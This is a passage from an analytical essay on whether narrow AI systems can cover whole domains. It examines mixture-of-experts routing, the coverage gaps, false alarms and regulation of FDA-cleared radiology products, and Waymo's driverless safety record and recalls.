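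| Model | Medicine | Law | Mixed general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Two fields can share experts a lot even at the highest of these scores. Suppose a layer has two experts, and medical questions use the first 80% of the time and the second 20%, while legal questions do the reverse. The isolation is then 0.53, although both fields use both experts.

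The active experts also change constantly as the text goes on. The probability that at least one expert stayed active for ten tokens in a row was between 0.46% and 0.73%, depending on the model. Such runs were rare, though well above what chance would produce, and experts stayed active somewhat longer on names and technical terms. Experts are used more for certain fields, in some cases much more, but they don't correspond to domains in the ordinary sense.

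Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on medical and legal text while pushing the router towards the experts it already used most for those fields. Accuracy on medical and legal tasks rose from 66% to 94.48%. They report this as an absolute gain of 42.8%, but the difference is 28.5 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text would probably have raised accuracy too, so the figure doesn't show how much the routing contributed.

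Like Drexler's translation system, mixture-of-experts models are weak evidence for building models separately, because their experts are trained together. Their routers also can't signal that no expert fits, because they pick the same number of experts for every token, however strange the input.

### What the radiology products cover

Radiology has gone further than almost any other field in using one model per question. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list in September. Radiology accounted for 1,230 of them, or 76%.

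The number of findings these products can detect is much smaller. An FDA official quoted by Allyn says the radiology devices include software that helps take images, outlines organs, measures things or sorts the queue of scans. Many products also do the same job as a competitor's. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) reports that 502 of the 740 companies on the list at the end of 2025 had just one device. The list is incomplete and does not show how many hospitals use a product.

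In the 2025 essay *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, first published in *Works in Progress*, the researcher Deena Mousa described how unevenly narrow models cover radiology. Most radiology models detect one finding in one type of image, such as lung nodules in a chest CT scan. Checking the same scan for broken ribs requires another model. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of the scans that American hospitals carry out. There are few products for the spine, the thyroid, the blood vessels, or the head and neck. Mousa attributes these gaps partly to developers' need for many labelled examples of a scan, and partly to the difficulty of some types of imaging, such as ultrasound, which has no standard angles.

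She concludes that the products together cover only a small fraction of real imaging tasks. Reading images also took up only 36% of staff radiologists' time in a 2012 study at three hospitals. The rest went to tasks such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If the products could do a quarter of the reading, they would cover about 9% of such a radiologist's working time. The share would be higher for radiologists who work from home and spend nearly all their time reading scans.

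### Many models on one scan

Routing is easier in radiology than in most fields, because a scan's file normally records the body part and the type of scanner. A hospital also doesn't have to guess which finding to look for, because it can run every product that accepts, say, an abdominal CT scan. Mousa describes platforms that run dozens or even hundreds of models this way and return a list of separate answers.

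But then false alarms add up. As Elad Walach, chief executive of the radiology company Aidoc, puts it, "Accuracy that works for one finding won't hold for many." A model's specificity is the share of people without a condition whom it doesn't flag. If a healthy patient's scan goes through 14 models with a specificity of 95% each, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51%. At 98% each, the chance is 25% with 14 models and 87% with 100. To keep it at 5% with 100 models, each would need a specificity of about 99.95%.

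Models for rare findings make this worse. Suppose a condition appears in one scan in 1,000, and a model for it detects 97% of cases with a specificity of 98%. In 100,000 scans, it would find 97 of the 100 real cases and raise 1,998 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 20 would be real. As a collection expands to cover rarer findings, a growing share of its models will be like this one.

Radiologists still read nearly every scan, so hospitals currently rely on them to notice what no model is built to detect. This is a sensible safeguard, but software can weaken it. In a 2004 trial that Mousa describes, specialists who read mammograms with prompts from an early detection program found barely half of the cancers. Another group read the same films without prompts and found 68%. The difference was largest for cancers the program had missed, apparently because many doctors took the absence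 of a prompt as a sign that the film was clean. That program was far cruder than current products, but doctors could make the same mistake with any collection of models that has gaps, because the absence of a prompt may mean either that a model found nothing or that no model checked for the condition.

### The same model at another hospital

Mousa reports that a product's accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals. The scanners may differ, or the staff may record data differently. Of the models in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from a single hospital. Developers also tend to leave blurry, dark and ambiguous images out of the training data, but hospitals still have to read such images. One radiologist told her about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because of the bright streaks they cause.

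A hospital therefore has to check each product on its own scans. This is hardest for the products that would fill the last gaps in coverage, because they look for rare findings. To measure a true detection rate of 90% to within about 5 percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 138 patients with the condition. If one scan in 500 shows the condition, it has to search 69,000 scans to find that many. If only one in 10,000 does, it has to search 1.4 million, which is more than most hospitals could.

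This checking takes time from the people the software was supposed to help. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026) reports that AI isn't yet delivering fast enough to relieve radiologists' workloads. It quotes a comparison with early self-driving cars, which needed twice as many people as an ordinary car.

### Broader radiology models

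In January 2026, the FDA cleared an Aidoc product that checks CT scans for 14 urgent conditions and moves likely cases up the queue. Aidoc says the conditions include appendicitis, a torn aorta and injuries to the spleen. Hall (2026), in *FDA Clears CT-Based AI Triage Platform from Aidoc*, reports that 11 of the 14 were new clearances and that the company built the product with a foundation model. In September, the FDA cleared another product that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays and is also built on a foundation model, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026).

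Mesko notes that as of that month the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI. The two facts are compatible, because a foundation model can power software that only flags or marks findings, without writing text. A hospital that buys Aidoc's product can check for 14 conditions with one model, which is simpler to install and maintain than 14 products, but the model doesn't cover any other conditions.

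Aidoc claims an average sensitivity (the share of real cases caught) of 97% and an average specificity of 98% for the 11 new conditions, according to AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance for CT triage system*. These are good figures if they hold up elsewhere. But they come from the company, and without a comparison to the best narrow model for each condition, we can't tell whether covering more conditions made the product less accurate.

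Models that draft a whole report would go further, because a report can mention anything visible in the image. In June, Aidoc (2026) announced that the FDA had given its software for drafting chest X-ray reports a "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to speed up review but does not permit its sale. Harrison.ai received the same designation in November for software that also uses earlier images and the patient's history. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company's announcement, says that radiologists' reporting time fell by 49% in a pilot study when they were shown a draft. In an internal test on 14 findings, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed.

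The second figure suggests that the model and the radiologist tend to miss different things, so they could do better together. It doesn't show that the model is better, because it doesn't count what the radiologist saw and the model missed, or any false findings the drafts introduced. Both sets of 14 conditions were also chosen in advance, so neither tests what happens with an unlisted condition.

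*Radiology's Last Exam* is a harder test of general models. In September 2025, Suvrankar Datta and colleagues gave radiologists and leading general models 50 cases that were much harder than a normal day's work. Board-certified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 51%, though with only 50 cases that score has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. These published results are old, and models have improved a great deal since.

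### Why regulation has favoured narrow products

Mesko counted 1,614 devices, of which 1,553 reached the market through 510(k), a procedure in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This suits narrow products. The maker of a new lung nodule detector, for example, can compare it with an older one on a limited set of scans. Software that drafts whole reports has no close predecessor, and its maker would need examples of every finding the report might mention.

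The rules are stricter for software that works without a doctor. According to Mousa, its maker must show that it will refuse any scan outside its competence, which is the detection problem again. One of the few products to pass is IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the back of the eye for damage from diabetes. It accepts only adults who haven't already been diagnosed with this damage, requires two images of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and stops and refers the patient to an eye specialist if the focus is poor. Such rules are possible to write because the task is narrow, but they mostly cover the patient's record and image quality. A sharp photograph of an eye with some other rare disease could pass them all, much as MYCIN accepted the cholera patient.

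Regulation also slows the growth of the collection and prevents anyone from building a model on demand for a patient who is waiting. Mousa writes that companies need new approval when they retrain a model. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that in April 2026 the FDA refused a petition to exempt some radiology software from review before sale. The agency cited variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after release, and said that clearing similar devices in the past doesn't remove the need to review new ones.

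The balance may shift, because in an August discussion paper the FDA (2026) raised the idea of assessing the competence of generative AI in a way loosely based on how doctors are trained and examined. Medical schools test students on only a sample of diseases and also rely on supervised work. A similar approach would suit a broad model better than a list of approved findings would. But National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper isn't even draft guidance. The lack of broad products on sale therefore reflects the rules as well as the technology, so it is weak evidence that narrow models work better.

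### What hospitals could measure

There is little evidence about how well even the existing products work for patients. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of 1,357 devices. Only 34 were linked to registered trials that followed patients forward in time, and only three had been tested on outcomes such as death or readmission. For radiology, TechTarget reports that 1% of devices had such trials, while AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* gives 3 of 1,059, or 0.3%. The researchers want companies to register trials before clearance and to test products on the populations that will use them.

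Such trials would show whether each product is worth having, but not whether the collection could ever become complete. To study that, hospitals could take every scan from several sites over a year, including the blurry ones, and run all the available products and a broad model on them without showing the results to the radiologists. Later surgery, laboratory tests and diagnoses would help establish what each scan had shown, since radiologists miss things too.

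The hospitals could then count how many findings had a product that looks for them, how many the products caught, and how often the system gave a warning when no product applied. They would need to count serious misses separately. They could also apply the Good–Turing method to the same records to estimate the chance that the next finding is of a kind not yet recorded.

Repeating the study each year with the products then on sale would show whether the uncovered share was still falling. If it kept falling towards the radiologists' miss rate without many false alarms, the collection would be complete enough for a hospital. If it levelled off well above that rate while companies kept adding products, the critics would be right about radiology. The broad model's results on findings that no product covers would then show whether a broad model could close the remaining gap.

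## Self-driving cars: rare cases inside a single domain

Companies that make radiology software often struggle to find enough scans of a rare disease. Makers of self-driving cars have far more data, because each car records what it passes and a large fleet drives millions of miles a week. Most people would call driving a single domain. If plentiful data can cover any domain completely, driving is a good candidate.

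Most of the public evidence comes from Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet that runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way in and around five US cities by the end of June 2026.

### Choosing where to drive

A company can restrict its self-driving cars to an "operational design domain", the conditions they are designed and approved to drive in, such as certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather. Waymo describes its cars as Level 4 on a scale from the standards body SAE International. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Level 4 car does all the driving and needs nobody to take over, but only in set areas or conditions. A taxi company can define the limits of its domain in writing and change them quickly, whereas language researchers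 disagree about where one domain ends.

Suppose a self-driving taxi makes a serious mistake once every 100,000 miles on ordinary roads, and once every 2,000 miles on fast roads in heavy rain, which make up 2% of its driving. In a million miles, it will make about ten mistakes on ordinary roads and ten on fast roads in heavy rain. The company can halve its mistakes and lose only 2% of its miles by refusing to drive in those conditions. But people still want those rides, so the taxis will cover less of the city's travel.

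Waymo did something similar in April 2026. An empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, in San Antonio according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US regulator, the company used weather controls and map changes that same day to stop its cars from driving at times and places with a higher risk of floods on fast roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

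Waymo's temporary fix made the cars safer by excluding a rare case from their domain, which reduced their coverage. It didn't make them better at judging water. Excluding cases this way only works if the company can tell in advance where the trouble will be. That is usually possible for a storm, which forecasters can predict, but not for a traffic light that fails while a car is waiting at it.

### How many miles are enough?

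One way to show that a driverless car is safe is to drive it a very long way and count the failures. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock, researchers at the American research organisation RAND, calculated how far that would be. If the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without one is

(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−F × n)

The chance of driving n miles without a failure falls to 5% when F × n is about 3, where F is the failure rate per mile. At a higher failure rate, the chance would be less than 5%. After n miles without a failure, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

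In 2013, American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show that a driverless car is at least that safe, a company would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million. To measure a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, the company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

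Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before putting the cars into use. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that putting imperfect cars on the road without waiting for proof of safety might help them improve faster and save more lives, but a bad crash could cause a backlash that stops the industry.

Individual rare cases take even more driving to test. Suppose a situation comes up once in 10 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that the car fails in fewer than 1% of such situations, a company would need the car to handle about 300 of them without a failure, which would take about 3 billion miles of ordinary driving.

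### What the mileage shows

Waymo has almost reached 275 million miles, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing someone in another car. That September, a motorcyclist died after running into the back of a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona. Other people's driving seems to have caused both crashes, but national death rates also count crashes regardless of who caused them. At the human rate in the RAND calculation, we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles, and the difference between two and three is far too small to show that the cars are less deadly.

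The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply about 3 such crashes instead of about 58, and about 183 crashes with any reported injury instead of 1,024.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers |
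|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Waymo began service in Austin and Atlanta later than in the other three cities. Its injury rate in Austin is slightly lower than in any of those three, and its rate in Atlanta is within their range. This suggests that its method also works in other large, warm American cities. It doesn't show how a car would do on its first day in an unfamiliar city, since Waymo prepares for each city before opening there. The Atlanta cars had no crashes with a serious injury, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of the same result.

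The company did this analysis itself, but the crash data come from reports it must file with NHTSA, which anyone can download, and peer-reviewed journals have published the method. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI also support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

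The comparison still applies only to the conditions Waymo has chosen. The human figures leave out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on city roads already mapped. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the cars' advantage over a sober, attentive driver is probably smaller.

A crash rate also leaves out many failures of coverage. A taxi that stops in the middle of a junction and waits for help may not hit anything, but it hasn't handled the case acceptably.

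### Stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped. The rule is well known, though a taxi encounters this situation on only a small share of its miles. Waymo's cars began breaking the rule in autumn 2025.

The cars often stopped correctly and then started again too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that it had designed the cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses, and that a software release in August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

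Austin's school district documented 19 violations. In one, according to NPR, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Waymo updated the software in November so that staying stopped for a bus took priority over getting out of the way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, but no collisions.

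The car had already recognised that it should stop, but two reasonable rules conflicted, so more photographs of school buses probably wouldn't have prevented the mistake. The car hadn't made this mistake before the August release. An improvement to one part of a system can therefore reduce coverage by breaking something that used to work.

Another car passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the fix. According to the preliminary account from the NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car had recognised a case that needed checking, which is what detectors for unfamiliar inputs are meant to do, but the human backup made the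 mistake. Five other vehicles, presumably with human drivers, also passed the bus.

In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses* notes that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished updating the cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo as saying it has had no citations since March, after significant improvements. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires someone to notice the violation.

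NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 incident in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries. Investigators are examining whether the car was cautious enough for a place with many young children at drop-off time. A car might follow every rule about buses and still not slow down as much as a careful driver would outside a school.

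### When the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

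But the cars sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a queue built up, and the cars waited in the road. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or longer. According to the city's transport authority, SFCTA, stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

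KQED also reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles when city supervisors held a hearing in March. Suppose each car asks for help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds. That would keep 25 operators busy. If a power cut made 800 of the cars ask ten times an hour, the total would rise to 10,200 requests an hour, which would take 85 operators to answer. With 70, the queue would grow by 1,800 requests every hour until the power came back or the cars left the road.

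The formulas for missing mass assume that cases arrive independently, but during a power cut the same unusual case reaches hundreds of cars at once. Human backup staff who easily handle a thousand unrelated problems over a week can fail when a thousand similar ones arrive within an hour. Human drivers also caused congestion that evening, but they didn't all need advice from the same 70 people.

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, has argued for a minimum standard for what counts as a safe stop, and wrote in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the power cut showed why one was needed. In his view, a car waiting for remote help still counts as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe enough state. If stopping in a traffic lane counted as safe enough, a company could claim its car had handled almost any unusual case.

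Waymo eventually suspended the service and brought its cars back in groups. It later gave the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also changed its staffing for emergencies. The fire and emergency departments wanted Waymo to connect its software to the warnings they issue when an area should be avoided, but Waymo's representative couldn't commit to that at the hearing.

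On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos stalled again in San Francisco, this time among crowds and traffic at the Independence Day fireworks. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show. Stalled cars trapped city shuttle buses behind them. The mayor asked the state to make companies prove that their cars can cope with large crowds and changing traffic patterns. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other major events, including World Cup games.

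Fireworks on 4 July are highly predictable, so their rarity in ordinary driving is a poor excuse. Waymo could have closed the area to its cars beforehand or simulated the traffic. After the power cut, it made changes for dark traffic signals and staffing, but these evidently didn't stop large numbers of cars from stalling for other reasons.

### Roadworks on the freeway

Waymo's cars showed another fault on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The system had either not recognised the construction zone or given too much priority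 to avoiding other hazards.

Waymo narrowed its domain by restricting freeway driving again, and wrote new software that made the cars better at recognising construction zones and slowed them down when they might be in one. It also gave remote assistants more ability to help. Freeway service began to return on 25 June, and all the driverless cars had the new software four days later. The first remedy had relied largely on knowing about closures, which was not enough when the cars met cones on the road.

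### Ways to reach more of the road

Waymo starts with detailed maps of the places it serves. The maps show where lanes and traffic lights should be, so the car can focus on whatever has changed. They also make it easy to keep cars off a road that might flood. However, someone has to keep them up to date, and a map can't show a cone that a worker put down five minutes ago.

The cars then learn from what the fleet encounters. In 271 million miles, a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles would come up about 27 times, but one that occurs once in a billion miles would have only a 24% chance of coming up at all. Someone who drives 13,500 miles a year for 60 years covers 810,000 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven about 335 times as far. Yet most drivers would handle a flooded road or a dark traffic light without having practised it hundreds of times. If the power-law result for missing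 mass applies to driving, ordinary fleet data will fill the remaining gaps more and more slowly.

Companies can use simulation to expose a car to rare cases more often. If a situation comes up once in 10 million miles, a thousand simulated versions give the car as many encounters as 10 billion miles of driving. Engineers can vary details such as the depth of floodwater or the position of traffic cones and see when the car fails. But they have to think of the situation first and simulate its important details accurately. For example, a simulator that made floodwater look realistic but didn't model how it lifts a car would be little help in deciding whether to cross.

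Newer simulators can create scenes that nobody has recorded. In February 2026, Waymo announced one based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned to generate interactive worlds from a broad collection of video. Waymo's examples included a tornado and an elephant in the road. These company demonstrations don't measure how much safer the cars became after training on such scenes.

Wayve, a British company, and Tesla rely less on local maps. Each trains a neural network to turn sensor data into driving, and wants the same network to work in many cities. Tesla trains its network largely on video from customers' cars. In 2025, Wayve reported that its system, which had been trained mostly in Britain, drove about as well in the United States after roughly 500 hours of American data. If so, a great deal of driving skill transfers between countries, even though the cars have to drive on the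 other side of the road.

But Wayve chose its own measure of performance, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Much of Tesla's published safety data also covers a system that a human driver supervises. Such figures measure the car and the driver together, since the driver can correct a mistake before it causes a crash, so they can't be compared directly with Waymo's driverless record. In a fair test, each company's cars would drive in the same unfamiliar city, the companies would publish how much local data they had used, and an outside group would count the interventions, stoppages and crashes.

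A company can also start with a model trained on more than driving. In 2024, Waymo researchers described EMMA, an experimental driving model based on Google's general model Gemini. It took in camera images and written instructions, such as a request to turn left, and produced a planned path as text. Training it on planning, object detection and road mapping together improved its performance on all three. However, it could process only a few images at a time, didn't use the laser and radar sensors on Waymo's cars, and needed a lot of computing power.

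Broad training could help most with scenes that are rare on the road but common elsewhere. Few driving records show a burning car, but the web has many pictures of fires and explanations of why people should keep away from them. That knowledge may not be enough to drive safely, though. The car in San Antonio had detected the floodwater but still needed to judge whether to stop at that speed. A model might also describe the danger correctly but react too late.

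### Was Ngo right about driving?

In 2020, Richard Ngo was confident that the task-based approach would produce superhuman self-driving cars well before the generalisation-based approach did. It seems to have done so, as measured by injuries on the streets where Waymo operates. Waymo built its system over many years with huge amounts of driving data, and a peer-reviewed comparison at 56.7 million miles already showed a large advantage over human drivers. Waymo's summary of that study gives 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

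Ngo's forecast also holds up on timing. General models can now do many kinds of office work, but no company has shown one driving a taxi safely without extensive training on driving. One reason may be weakness at fast, precise movements, which GPT-6 Astra showed in robot tests. Driving also suits the task-based approach because the task stays much the same from one trip to the next, every trip produces more data, and a car can often slow down when the situation is unclear.

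But the cars are "superhuman" only in a narrow sense. Within their approved conditions, they have far fewer injury crashes than people do. There isn't enough evidence to say the same about deaths, and a human driver is clearly better at getting out of an ambulance's way during a power cut. We also don't know how the cars would perform in a snowstorm or on an unmapped mountain road.

Waymo's use of broad pretraining makes it harder to tell whether narrow or general training explains its safety record. In December 2025, the company said that its driving system included a component trained using Gemini to interpret rare and complicated scenes, such as a burning vehicle. The system still learned from an enormous amount of driving data, so it is much closer to the task-based end of Ngo's spectrum than a general model that drives from instructions alone. But if knowledge from outside driving now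 prevents many of its rarest mistakes, its latest safety record is not due to narrow training alone.

Waymo could help settle this by publishing when it introduced the component and what it contributes. It could also replay recorded incidents through two versions of the system, one that started from Gemini and one trained only on driving, giving both the same driving data and similar computing power. Incidents unlike anything in that data would be the most informative. The test would need roughly a thousand such incidents for each version to reliably distinguish a 2% failure rate from a 4% one. Waymo would also need simulations or closed-track trials, because a recording can't show how other drivers would have reacted to a different move.

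Repeating the test in cities new to both versions would show whether broad training reduces the amount of local data a version needs. To measure coverage as well as safety, the company would have to report, for each version, how many trips it refused, how often the cars requested help, and how long they blocked traffic. Otherwise a version could look better because it avoided the difficult trips.
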